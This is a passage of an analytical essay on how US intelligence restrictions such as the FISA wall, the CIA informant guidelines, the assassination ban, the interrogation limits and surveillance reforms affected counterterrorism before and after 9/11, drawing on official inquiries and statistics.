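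## What inquiries found about the FISA wall and the September 11 attacks

The strongest argument that a reform weakened the agencies when they most needed their capabilities concerns the wall between the FBI's intelligence and criminal investigators. In the last days of August 2001, FBI headquarters refused to let a criminal investigator in New York join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al Qaeda operative who had entered the country in July. On 11 September, he and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the hijackers of the airliner that hit the Pentagon. Several official inquiries later examined who had built the wall and whether the rules required the refusal.

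### How a certification became a wall

When Congress passed FISA in 1978, it required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of a wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence. This was meant to stop officials from using a FISA order when they were really after something else. Congress did not object to prosecutions, and the House committee's report on the bill described a criminal trial as one lawful way to protect the country against spies and terrorists.

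A stricter test came from *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung* (1980), a spying case in which the government had placed wiretaps without a warrant before FISA existed. A federal appeals court let prosecutors use the recordings only up to the point when the investigation became "primarily" a criminal one, which it determined by when Justice Department prosecutors had taken a central role. Other appeals courts then applied this "primary purpose" test to FISA wiretaps with little attention to the statute's wording, although one declined to distinguish so finely between criminal and intelligence aims. Even the courts that adopted the test allowed the FISA evidence in the cases before them.

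Justice Department lawyers accepted the test in the 1980s. FBI agents could brief prosecutors in the Criminal Division. The prosecutors could advise on how to keep a prosecution possible but could not run the investigation. This unwritten arrangement broke down in 1994, after the FBI arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames for espionage. Richard Scruggs had just taken over the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which presented FISA applications to the special court. He thought agents and prosecutors had worked so closely on the Ames case that they had put the wiretaps at legal risk. He proposed that the FBI contact prosecutors only with his office's permission, and that a "Chinese wall" divide the agents as well as the lawyers.

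The FBI and the Criminal Division objected. Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick set up a working group, and Attorney General Janet Reno signed the resulting procedures on 19 July 1995. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, emphasizes how much these procedures allowed. They required the FBI to notify the Criminal Division when an intelligence investigation turned up signs of a significant federal crime. They did not give Scruggs's office control over such contacts or limit what FBI agents could tell one another. But officials also had to avoid even "the appearance" that prosecutors were directing an investigation.

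Scruggs had lost the argument, but his review office kept acting as gatekeeper, and the FBI went along. Agents who wanted to talk to prosecutors asked the FBI's lawyers, who sent them to the review office, which usually advised against it. The FBI's deputy director, Robert Bryant, warned that unapproved contact was a "career stopper." According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), FBI consultations with the Criminal Division fell dramatically after the 1995 procedures.

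Officials knew about the problem before the attacks. A 1999 inspector general's report found that agents largely misunderstood the procedures, and that Bryant wrongly thought they required the review office's approval. A departmental inquiry found in 2000 that the FBI and the review office treated the Criminal Division as "radioactive." Congress's auditors reported in July 2001 that agents were still avoiding prosecutors. In 1997, a working group had considered asking Reno to restate her procedures, but its members saw little point in a memorandum that only repeated them. Reno turned down two reform proposals in late 2000 because the review office had not agreed to them.

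Meanwhile the FISA court added restrictions of its own. In an ordinary espionage case, agents gathered intelligence first and prosecutors took over at the end, but terrorism cases did not follow that order. Osama bin Laden, for example, kept planning attacks after a grand jury indicted him in June 1998. When warnings multiplied in December 1999, the court approved new wiretaps but barred anyone from sharing the results with prosecutors or agents on the related criminal cases without its permission. It lifted this restriction in March 2000, but that year the review office began telling the court about errors in what proved to be roughly 100 applications. Many of the applications described separate criminal and intelligence teams in New York, although the agents had worked on both sides.

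The court reimposed its condition and required everyone who saw the material to sign a form acknowledging the limits. Agents called the form "a contempt letter." In March 2001 the court refused further affidavits from an FBI supervisor who had signed inaccurate ones. An internal investigation concluded in 2003 that the errors came from flaws in the process, such as a lack of training, not misconduct. Witnesses told the Justice Department Inspector General that the court's sanctions and the investigation had by then contributed to a climate of fear among counterterrorism staff at FBI headquarters.

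The NSA restricted more of its reports than anyone had asked. In December 1999 Reno approved surveillance of three people overseas on condition that the resulting reports carried a warning not to pass their contents to criminal investigators without the review office's permission. NSA staff found it too hard to work out which reports the condition covered, so they put the warning on all reports related to bin Laden. A year later the agency put a similar warning on all its counterterrorism reports, with an exception for direct threats to life. The NSA said that checking each report first would have slowed its delivery to the FBI.

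### The search for Mihdhar and Hazmi

The wall played no part in the agencies' first failures to track Mihdhar and share what they knew about him. The NSA picked up his travel plans in December 1999. In January 2000 the CIA obtained photographs of him meeting other al Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, but it lost track of the group when three of the men moved on to Bangkok. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA drafted a message telling the bureau about Mihdhar's American visa. CBS News reported that nobody sent it and that everyone involved later claimed to remember nothing about it. Mihdhar and Hazmi entered the United States on 15 January and lived openly in San Diego, where they came to know an FBI informant.

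On 11 June 2001, analysts from FBI headquarters and the CIA met the New York agents investigating al Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000. An FBI analyst, whom the inspector general's report calls Donna, showed the agents three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs and asked whether they recognized a suspect. The agents asked why the men had been under surveillance. Donna had read NSA reports about the meeting, but they carried the warning about criminal investigators. She could have asked the review office for permission to share them. Instead she told the agents she could say no more because of "the wall."

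A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had a visa, that he had named New York as his destination, and that Hazmi had already traveled to the United States. No warning covered this information, but the analyst said nothing, and the agents left without learning it. He later explained that he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

On 22 August, Donna and an FBI colleague working at the CIA learned that Mihdhar had entered the country twice, most recently on 4 July. Both men were on a watchlist two days later. On 28 August, Donna asked the New York office to find Mihdhar. She addressed the request to an intelligence agent, but his supervisor also forwarded it to the Cole investigators. When one of them asked her for more information, she told him that the wall barred him from the search and that he had to destroy his copy.

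The agent asked for a legal opinion. By Donna's account, the FBI's national security lawyers told her that the bureau could open only an intelligence case on Mihdhar and that no criminal agent could attend an interview with him. The agent replied that the wall applied only to information from FISA wiretaps. He warned in writing that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand why the FBI had held back resources. Donna answered that she had not made the rules and that the FISA court had ordered them.

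Grewe concluded that the agent had read the rules correctly. None of the information about Mihdhar came from a FISA wiretap, so the court's orders did not apply. The FBI had not gathered it in an intelligence investigation, so the 1995 procedures did not apply either. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the Cole case, which was already open. Even the warning on the NSA reports was no longer an obstacle, because Donna had obtained the NSA's permission to share them with criminal agents, but she did not tell the agent about it.

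The Justice Department Inspector General blamed the wall more directly, finding that it had kept criminal investigators out of the search, but attributed the analyst Donna's silence in June partly to "beliefs about what the wall required." The two accounts are compatible. If the lawyers gave the advice Donna reported, the mistake went beyond one analyst. Five months earlier, the court had barred a supervisor at the agency they were advising.

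The search stayed with the intelligence side, which assigned it to one agent. Donna later told investigators that she had considered it just another lead and had given it no particular urgency. Excluding the criminal agents therefore kept the people most eager to find Mihdhar out of the search.

### Moussaoui's laptop

On 15 August 2001 the FBI's Minneapolis office learned that a French citizen named Zacarias Moussaoui was taking lessons at a flight school in Eagan, Minnesota. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plot. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui the next day for overstaying his visa. He had a laptop and a bag of papers, which the agent could not search without a warrant.

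The agent described hypothetical facts like Moussaoui's to a local prosecutor, who said they were close to enough for a criminal warrant. Agents at headquarters were more doubtful, so Minneapolis decided to ask for a FISA order instead. That required evidence that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power, so the FBI asked the CIA and its own offices in Europe to help find a link. Minneapolis also wanted to open a criminal case, but headquarters forbade it, fearing that the FISA court would then be less willing to approve a search. Neither the law nor the 1995 procedures prohibited a parallel criminal case.

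Minneapolis also asked headquarters to get the review office's permission to approach the local prosecutors formally, but the procedures called for the Criminal Division's consent. Headquarters neither corrected the error nor asked anyone for permission. In late August it decided that the evidence linking Moussaoui to a foreign power was too weak and planned to deport him without a search. The agents could then have gone back to the prosecutors for a criminal warrant, because they no longer had a FISA application to protect, but the witnesses later said this had not occurred to them.

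Coleen Rowley, the lawyer for the FBI's Minneapolis office, later alleged that probable cause had been "clear" and that headquarters had deliberately put up "roadblocks." The Justice Department Inspector General disagreed on both points but faulted headquarters for its conservatism about FISA and for failing to reconsider a criminal warrant. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Interim Report on FBI Oversight* (2003) put more weight on ignorance of the law, finding that key FBI agents and officials lacked adequate training in FISA and basic criminal law. The committee's questions led the FBI to send every field office an explanation of probable cause in September 2002.

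In Moussaoui's case, the law itself was an obstacle. FISA's definition of a foreign power covers any group preparing for international terrorism, so the FBI did not need to tie him to a well-known organization. But it did need to tie him to a group, because a foreigner acting alone did not qualify, however alarming his plans. An emergency request would not have helped, because emergency approval requires the same standard of proof. After the attacks, the Justice Department asked Congress to extend FISA to individual foreign terrorists, but it named no specific cases that showed the need when the committee requested them.

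### What the statute, the procedures and mistaken beliefs each cost

| Obstacle | Source | Search for Mihdhar | Moussaoui's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence tying the target to a foreign power | FISA | Not needed to look for him | A real obstacle |
| Criminal Division's consent before agents approached local prosecutors | 1995 procedures | Did not apply | Applied, but headquarters never asked for it |
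| Ban on giving FISA results to criminal agents | FISA court orders from December 1999 | Did not apply | Did not apply |
| Permission to share NSA reports | Warning added by the NSA | Applied; permission came when Donna asked in August | No role |
| Criminal agents must stay out of an intelligence case | Mistaken belief | Kept the Cole agent out | Headquarters blocked a criminal case |

On this evidence, over-compliance did more damage in August 2001 than any written rule. The clearest example is the warning on the NSA reports, because a remedy existed that nobody used in June, and it worked as soon as someone tried it.

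The courts confirmed that FISA had never required a wall, but only after another year of dispute. The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 loosened the purpose test and expressly allowed intelligence and criminal investigators to coordinate. The next month, the FISA court still ordered the Justice Department to follow the 1995 procedures, as later amended, in every case before it. When the department wrote looser procedures in 2002, the court rejected part of them, and the government made the first appeal in FISA's history.

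In *In re Sealed Case* (2002), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review reversed the lower court. FISA defines an American agent of a foreign power largely by criminal conduct, so evidence that such a person is a spy or terrorist is usually both foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime. The judges therefore called separating the two a "false dichotomy" and held that the 1978 act clearly had not limited the use of such evidence in prosecutions. They criticized the test from the *Truong* case for creating "perverse organizational incentives," since closer cooperation between officials made an investigation legally riskier. They also found it ironic that the PATRIOT Act, by requiring "a significant purpose," had written the distinction into law for the first time. In practice, the government could now meet this requirement if it had a realistic option of dealing with the target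 other than by prosecution.

The ruling does not prove that the department could have won the same argument earlier. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had ever made it before a court or Congress. They ruled a year after the attacks and treated the terrorist threat as a crucial factor in finding the amended act constitutional. Before 2001, every official who helped draft the 1995 procedures, including the New York prosecutors who complained about them, had accepted the primary purpose test.

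The rules were partly responsible for officials' fear. A standard that forbids even the appearance of control encourages people to avoid meetings altogether. An agent who shared too much, or described the wall inaccurately, risked his career, while the duty to notify prosecutors went largely unenforced through three critical reports. Goldsmith's account of timid officials fits this well, although here the threat came from a court and a government office, not from Congress.

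The ordinary bureaucratic caution that Richard Posner described explains some of the failures to share information that the wall does not. CIA officers did not work under the 1995 procedures, yet they failed to pass on what they knew in January 2000 and again in June 2001. The inspector general also found that FBI staff misunderstood how the CIA reported information, and that field offices lacked suitable rooms and equipment for handling secrets. As many as 25 agents on a squad shared one or two secure telephones.

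### The argument over blame

Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission in April 2004 that the wall had been the most important structural obstacle to preventing the attacks, according to OODA Loop. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying that the government "had blinded itself to its enemies." He traced the failures of 2001 to the July 1995 procedures and to a March 1995 memorandum signed by Gorelick, who was a member of the Commission when he testified.

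Gorelick denied building the wall, and the documents mostly support her. The March memorandum covered two New York cases, both of which had ended by 2001, and it required intelligence agents to notify criminal investigators about serious crimes. Gorelick told the Commission's staff that she had not drafted the memorandum, and Scruggs confirmed this. On 6 August 2001, Ashcroft's deputy, Larry Thompson, reaffirmed the 1995 procedures and widened the duty to report crimes. Grewe concluded that Ashcroft's testimony did not fairly and accurately reflect the role of the 1995 documents.

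A writer at National Review accused the Commission of protecting Gorelick. Her membership was a conflict of interest, but the finding about the scope of the 1995 documents follows from their text and from the source of the information about Mihdhar, so it does not depend on trusting the Commission. Gorelick's defense is weaker on what happened after the documents were issued, because she remained deputy attorney general until May 1997 and prosecutors complained to her about the procedures in December 1995 and again in November 1996.

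Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel and later head of policy at the Department of Homeland Security, makes a better case against the wall than Ashcroft did. Baker had once supported it as a harmless protection for defendants. He thinks Ashcroft's attack on Gorelick was somewhat unfair and distracted the Commission from the role of the FISA court. The court had turned guidelines into orders and then punished an agent for inaccurate statements about them. According to Baker, the new demands for accuracy also delayed applications so much that wiretaps on al Qaeda suspects lapsed in the year before the attacks. The inspector general's evidence of fear supports his account. But the court was reacting to dozens of false statements, and it would have been a poor check on secret wiretaps if it had ignored them.

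David Kris, a Justice Department official who had worked on the failed reforms, told the Commission's staff why the department had not changed the rules. The FISA court, angry about the errors, was unlikely to approve more sharing. An appeal would have gone to a court that had never met, and one of its judges had expressed doubt that FISA was constitutional. Losing could have endangered FISA wiretaps altogether. Kris later helped write the government's successful brief in *In re Sealed Case*. His account attributes the problem to how courts and officials interpreted FISA rather than to the act itself.

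The inquiries therefore support Ashcroft and Baker's view that the harm was real, and Gorelick and Kris's view of its source. It is less clear whether the law had to change. The Federation of American Scientists observed that if the law was not the problem, changing it might not be the solution. Its writer also admitted that public interest critics, himself included, had called the FISA court a "rubber stamp" in the 1990s, which probably did not help. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* reports that most experts considered new statutes essential to change how the agencies behaved. The events of 2002 favor a middle position, since the wall came down only when a new statute, new procedures and an appeal court's ruling all supported removing it.

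### Whether the plot could have been stopped

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) identified four occasions in 2001 when the CIA or the FBI could have renewed the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi. The inspector general counted five opportunities for the FBI to learn about the two men, beginning in January 2000. Most of these opportunities passed without anyone invoking the wall. If CIA officers had sent the drafted message, the FBI would have had about 20 months to find the two men, who were living openly, instead of the two weeks it had after Donna's request of 28 August.

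Including the Cole agent would have prevented the attacks only if his squad had found Mihdhar within those two weeks, the government had then had grounds to hold him, and his detention had exposed the other hijackers or made them give up. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would have been one in eight, but the real odds are unknown. Mihdhar had used his own name, which would have helped, and the squad had more people and faster legal tools than the intelligence agents. But 17 other hijackers were ready, and the plot's leaders might have carried on without him.

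The Moussaoui case is even less certain, because a judge would first have had to find the evidence sufficient, and the inspector general doubted that it was. The Senate Judiciary Committee called it impossible to say what could have prevented the attacks. The head of the San Diego FBI office protested that the inspector general had greatly exaggerated the chance that local agents could have prevented them, though he was defending his own office.

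Investigators who begin with a disaster know which leads mattered. In August 2001 Donna had a name on a list, and her request looked like many others. Hindsight makes her decision look worse than it did then, but does not change what the rules allowed, which Grewe could check against the documents. The inquiries are therefore much more reliable about why the FBI excluded the agent than about what he would have achieved. They also did not assess the wall's benefits, because investigators looking for the causes of an attack had no reason to count the prosecutions it may have protected or the misuse of FISA it may have prevented.

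## What inquiries found about limits on informants, killing and interrogation

The wall affected what investigators could share once the government had a lead. Critics blamed other rules for leads the CIA never obtained and operations it never carried out. Three of those rules followed scandals: the agency's 1995 guidelines on informants, the presidential ban on assassination, and the statutes on interrogation.

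### Informants with records of abuse

In the early 1990s the CIA was paying a Guatemalan colonel whom critics linked to two murders. Investigators later concluded that he had not taken part in them. But they found that several of the agency's Guatemalan sources faced credible allegations of assassination, torture or kidnapping, and that the CIA had told Congress too little about them. In 1995 the agency dropped some informants with such records, in what became known as the "asset scrub," and issued guidelines for recruiting new ones.

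The guidelines allowed officers in the field to recruit people who had committed abuses if headquarters approved first (Human Rights Watch, 2001). Even so, the National Commission on Terrorism, a bipartisan group set up by Congress, concluded in *Good Intelligence is the Best Weapon Against International Terrorism* (2000) that the procedures had "deterred and delayed" the recruitment of useful informants and left the United States too dependent on foreign intelligence services. It also linked the guidelines to a fall in morale unmatched since the 1970s, with many officers resigning or retiring early. The commission recommended exempting terrorist informants from the rules.

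The commission's chairman, L. Paul Bremer, explained the objection at a June 2000 hearing, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the National Commission on Terrorism* (2000). He said an officer who wanted to recruit a member of a terrorist group faced a series of committees that began by presuming the recruitment was a bad idea. By the time they finished, the potential recruit might have gone or the attack might have happened. Bremer wanted officers to be as free to use such people as American prosecutors are to use criminal informants. Senator Richard Bryan, the Senate committee's vice chairman, defended the review, accepting that the CIA sometimes had to work with violent people but arguing that a senior official should decide when.

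The CIA answered that headquarters had never turned down a request to recruit a valuable terrorist source. Senator Richard Shelby, the chairman, replied that the rules might have done damage by reducing officers' initiative. Both could be right, because discouraged officers may not have made requests at all. A better test would compare the number of proposed recruitments and the time each approval took before and after 1995. The commission's chapter on intelligence does not include those figures.

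The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) reviewed a congressional inquiry that had listed the informant guidelines among the reasons the CIA had no source in al Qaeda's inner circle. The investigators agreed that the guidelines might have created a climate that inhibited some recruitment, but they could not confirm the effect or determine its size. They did not think the CIA had relied too much on foreign services, though they criticized it for putting too little effort into developing its own sources.

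The commission found that the guidelines for FBI terrorism investigations, some 41 pages long, gave agents enough legal authority but were so confusing that some agents held back. For the FBI, it recommended clearer guidance but no change to the limits themselves. It did not explain why the same remedy would have failed at the CIA.

The Associated Press' *CIA eases rules on recruiting informants* (2001) reported that, after the September 11 attacks, the CIA let officers immediately recruit sources with information on terrorist threats. Officers had to inform the head of the clandestine service within a few days, and he still had to approve the recruitment. This works like the emergency exception in FISA. Congress also passed a law requiring the agency to eliminate its 1995 guidelines. In July 2002, AccessWDUN reported that Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia congressman, complained that officers still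 had to notify headquarters and avoided time-sensitive recruitments because of the paperwork. If he was right, some of their reluctance came from administrative requirements that repealing the 1995 guidelines could not remove.

### Authority to kill or capture bin Laden

Executive Order 12333 still banned assassination, and CIA managers were wary of anything that resembled it. In 1997 agency officers and a group of Afghan tribal fighters began planning to seize Osama bin Laden at Tarnak Farms, a walled compound near Kandahar, and fly him out for trial. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of its final report, describes how the plan stalled. A presidential finding from 1986 probably gave the CIA enough authority, but senior managers wanted a new document, perhaps because they remembered the charge that the agency was a "rogue elephant." James Pavitt,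 the second-ranking official in the CIA's operations branch, appears to have thought the raid slightly resembled an assassination. He also did not want to take several million dollars from his own budget or ask Congress for the money.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, canceled the raid in May 1998 on the advice of his chief operations officers, who doubted that the Afghans could carry it out. Gary Schroen, the lead officer in the field, put the chance of capturing or killing bin Laden at about 40 percent, and other CIA officials put the chance of success at 30 percent. Schroen called the plan the best the agency would come up with, and no later capture plan before the attacks was as fully prepared.

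The military tried to kill bin Laden despite the ban on assassination. After al Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, President Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes on a camp in Afghanistan where the CIA expected to find bin Laden. The missiles probably missed him by a few hours. Administration lawyers reasoned that killing someone who posed an imminent threat was self-defense under the law of armed conflict, and therefore not assassination.

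The CIA worked under separate presidential memoranda for covert action, and their wording kept changing. In August 1998 Clinton authorized the Afghan fighters to use force only while trying to capture bin Laden. On Christmas Eve he approved a memorandum allowing them to kill him if capture was not feasible. In February 1999 the CIA asked to give the same instructions to the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main armed opponents, but Clinton crossed out the key language and wrote something vaguer. He later told the 9/11 Commission that he could not remember why. Lawyers then went back to the August wording for other groups. A December 1999 memorandum covered bin Laden's lieutenants and again authorized capture, though the Commission noted that it allowed lethal force if necessary.

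White House officials and CIA officers understood the CIA's authority to kill Osama bin Laden differently. According to *Intelligence Policy*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, senior White House aides thought Clinton clearly wanted bin Laden dead. Every CIA official the staff interviewed on the subject, from Tenet down to the man who briefed the agents in the field, believed that, outside one defined contingency, the agency could kill him only during a credible attempt to capture him. One former head of the CIA's counterterrorism center said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden. Yet both sides agreed that nobody at the CIA had ever complained to the White House that the authority was too narrow or unclear.

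The confusion may have mattered most with the Northern Alliance. Its commander, Ahmed Shah Massoud, laughed and told the Americans they were crazy when a CIA officer read him the instructions. Schroen thought the requirement to attempt capture had inhibited Massoud's forces without stopping them. But bin Laden usually stayed near Kandahar, far from Massoud's front lines, and by December 1999 the CIA put the chance that Massoud would act against him at less than 15 percent.

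The tribal fighters received the wider permission of December 1998 but did not attack bin Laden in 1999 either. They said they would try to take him alive and that their own beliefs and laws limited them. The 9/11 Commission called the dispute over authority "somewhat academic" because nobody had tested the limits of that authority. Most of the other missed chances had little to do with the ban.

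| Option | Reasons that officials gave for not acting | Role of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan raid on Tarnak Farms, May 1998 | Doubts about the fighters; civilian deaths; recriminations if bin Laden died | Indirect: fear that a failed capture would look like assassination |
| Missiles at a house in Kandahar, December 1998 | Intelligence judged half reliable; civilian casualty estimates from about 100 to 300; a nearby mosque | None recorded |
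| Missiles at a desert hunting camp, February 1999 | Risk of killing Emirati officials; doubts about the intelligence | None recorded |
| Missiles at Kandahar, May 1999 | Doubts about the intelligence; civilian casualties | None recorded |
| U.S. special operations forces on the ground, late 1999 | Bases, distance, and fear of a failed mission | None recorded |

The doubts about intelligence were sometimes justified. In December 1998 bin Laden left his room unexpectedly, so the missiles would have missed. The decision not to strike in May 1999 is harder to defend, because several sources had reported his location in detail over five days and nights. A senior military officer knew of no one at the Pentagon or the CIA who thought a strike was a bad gamble. But Tenet reportedly gave the intelligence no better than even odds of being right, and American aircraft had just bombed the Chinese embassy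 in Belgrade because of a CIA error. The August 1998 strikes had also drawn public ridicule, and officials worried that another miss would win bin Laden recruits.

Policy was the larger obstacle to using American troops. The CIA estimated a 95 percent chance that special operations forces would capture bin Laden if sent, and a less than 5 percent chance that the president would send them. The first figure deserves caution because the CIA would not have carried out the mission. Nobody gave the White House a plan for the long deployment and regional bases that such an operation required. Officials also told the Commission that invading Afghanistan was almost unthinkable before the attacks.

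Other investigators gave the law somewhat more weight. The congressional inquiry had criticized the government for neither lifting the ban on assassination nor clearly authorizing the CIA to kill bin Laden, and the CIA for not exploiting the ambiguity. The CIA Office of Inspector General agreed that the restrictions narrowed the range of permissible operations, but thought managers had been right not to exploit the ambiguity, given the law and the CIA's past trouble with covert action. It blamed the operation's failure on the agency's weak covert-action capabilities and its dependence on one group of Afghans of questionable reliability. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they review, but this finding reflected worse on the CIA than a legal explanation would have.

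The CIA's *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report* (2015), apparently Tenet's own reply, puts the responsibility on policy. The Clinton administration had chosen not to invade Afghanistan, and the Bush administration did not expand the covert-action authorities until September 2001.

Killing bin Laden might not have prevented the attacks. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told the Senate committee in June 2000 that capturing him would have a modest short-term effect because able lieutenants ran much of his organization. Pavitt and Tenet gave President-elect Bush similar advice about killing him.

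### Whether the banned interrogation methods worked

The limits on interrogation ended an existing CIA practice. After the 2001 attacks, the agency held suspects in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding (simulated drowning) and prolonged sleep deprivation. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, but it did not require the CIA to follow the Army's interrogation manual, which bans waterboarding.

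The Bush administration used that gap. Bush said a 2006 law on military trials allowed the CIA's program to continue, and his 2007 executive order set new rules for it. Physicians for Human Rights objected in *Leave No Marks* that the order did not explicitly rule out the techniques the CIA had authorized in 2002. In 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have applied the Army's manual to the CIA, so the manual did not bind the agency until Obama's 2009 order. The 2015 statute that confirmed Obama's order also requires regular reviews of the manual to ensure that its methods do not involve force or the threat of force.

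In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee released the summary of its Democratic majority's study of the CIA's program. Committee staff had examined more than six million pages of agency records. They counted 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had subjected at least 39 of them to the enhanced techniques. They also found that seven of the 39 produced no intelligence while in CIA custody, and that others gave accurate information before the harsh treatment began or without it. The staff then checked the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often in defense of the program and concluded that the agency's account of each was wrong in fundamental respects, usually because the information had come earlier or from another source.

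Much of the dispute is about whether prisoners gave useful information before or after the CIA used enhanced techniques on them. In April 2002 a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah told FBI agents about a plan for a radioactive bomb, and his information helped identify an American, Jose Padilla. The CIA did not formally begin using the techniques on him until August, so the committee gave them no credit. The CIA responded that interrogators had already been depriving Abu Zubaydah of sleep, which later became one of the techniques. They also disagreed about the courier who eventually led the CIA to bin Laden. The committee found that the prisoner Hassan Ghul gave the most accurate information about the courier before the CIA used the techniques on him. The CIA replied that he was speculating at first and gave more concrete information after the CIA used them.

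The CIA admitted serious failures in running the program, especially at the start, but maintained that prisoners who underwent the techniques had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks and capture terrorists. It took no position on whether the techniques were the reason, and John Brennan, then its director, said nobody could know whether the prisoners would have given the same information without them. Republicans on the committee objected that its staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, but the omission weakens the study's account of what interrogators learned and why they acted as they did.

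The study is strongest where dates show that a prisoner gave information before the CIA used the techniques, and weaker on what prisoners revealed afterwards, since nobody knows what patient questioning would have obtained. The CIA could have reduced this uncertainty by comparing methods, but it acknowledged that it had never carried out a comprehensive, independent evaluation. If the techniques' effect is unknowable, as Brennan said, the agency also cannot show that it lost anything when Congress banned them.

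The last prisoner subjected to the CIA's "enhanced" interrogation techniques, Muhammad Rahim, endured long sleep deprivation in 2007. His interrogation produced no intelligence reports, but a single case is weak evidence about whether the techniques work. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war who sponsored the 2005 and 2015 laws restricting interrogation methods, also opposed the techniques on moral grounds, whatever intelligence they produced.

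### Binding rules, misreadings and excuses

A limit is binding if officials wanted to do something, were able to do it, and gave it up because the rule prohibited it. By that standard, the recruitment guidelines were not binding, since they prohibited no recruitment and the CIA reported no refusals. They could still have done harm by causing delay or over-compliance, and the commission's testimony makes some of both likely. Officers may also have used the paperwork as an excuse to avoid recruits who could ruin a career, as one would expect from Richard Posner's account of ordinary caution.

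The CIA's instructions on bin Laden were binding on paper for most of the period, and the agency's officers generally read them correctly, while White House aides believed the documents allowed more than they did. But with no force able and willing to carry out a killing, the wording probably made little difference. The CIA's failure to ask for clearer authority suggests that its leaders were not eager to have it. The inspector general thought their caution reasonable, and presidents and generals also hesitated over missile strikes, which the assassination ban did not cover, so it would be too harsh to call the restrictions an excuse.

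The interrogation limits became fully binding on the CIA in 2009. In 2005 the administration had read a broad prohibition narrowly enough to keep part of the program, which was the opposite of over-compliance. The CIA eventually lost techniques it had used, but the Senate's evidence suggests they added little. The Senate study covered a program that had ended by 2009, so it could not show whether the 2015 statute has since hampered interrogators.

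## What counts and audits show about surveillance reforms

The inquiries into the wall, bin Laden and interrogation reconstructed a few decisions in detail, but they could not show how often a rule gets in the way of useful work in an ordinary year. The government has published enough figures to attempt an answer for two surveillance programs. The first is the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records, which Congress cut back in 2015. The second is the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, which a court, the Justice Department and Congress restricted in stages between 2018 and 2024.

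### Phone records in bulk, and what replaced them

Until 2015 the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, under an order that a special court renewed about every 90 days. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. If analysts suspected that a number belonged to a terrorist, they could search the records for its contacts.

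After Edward Snowden disclosed the program, two bodies with access to secret files assessed its results. In December 2013, President Obama's review group concluded that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks," according to the Cato Institute. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported that it could not identify one threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Over seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

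This is better evidence than a count of attacks would be, because agents follow leads every week and the program had many chances over seven years to produce a useful one.

Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, phone companies kept the call records. The NSA needed a court order for each suspect's number and could then obtain the records of that number and of the numbers in contact with it. Even this narrower program brought in 434 million records from 14 orders in 2018, counting duplicates. That year the NSA began deleting all the records it had collected under the new law, because the companies had sent it some it had no authority to receive.

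The new program cost more than $100 million over three years, the PCLOB later reported, and the data errors kept recurring despite the NSA's efforts to fix them. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA* that the agency issued 15 intelligence reports drawing on the records, only two of which gave the FBI new information. After the first, agents vetted a person and took no further action. The second led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

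The NSA suspended the program in early 2019, citing its intelligence value, its costs and the compliance problems, according to the PCLOB. The legal authority expired in March 2020. Agencies seldom give up a power before they have to, so the suspension is strong evidence that this one was worth little. The 2015 restrictions don't seem to have ruined a useful tool, since the unrestricted version had done no better by the board's account. The reform therefore probably caused almost no loss of capability.

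### How the FBI's searches fell

The FBI's searches come closer to an experiment, because the rules changed several times while officials kept counting. In a U.S. person query, an employee searches the bureau's Section 702 data for information about an American. The bureau holds only the data related to its own full national security investigations, which covered about 3 percent of targets in 2025. A search is lawful only if the employee is looking for foreign intelligence, tailors the search to that purpose, and has specific facts suggesting it will succeed.

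Audits found few problems in the program's first years. From about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed a rising number of improper searches, many by employees who misunderstood the standard. In 2018 the special court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff carried them out, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The bureau then required employees to justify each search in writing, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. This history comes from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered in the 2024 renewal.

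The table gives the number of U.S. person queries for each year ending in November.

| Year | Earlier count | Current count | Main change that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 1.3 million | 852,894 | None; written justifications began in 2019 |
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 | Lawyers must approve certain bulk searches; systems leave out Section 702 data by default |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 | Deputy director must approve searches on politicians and journalists |
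| 2023 | None | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | None | 5,518 | New act requires approval for every U.S. person query |
| 2025 | None | 7,413 | FBI disables an untracked search tool |

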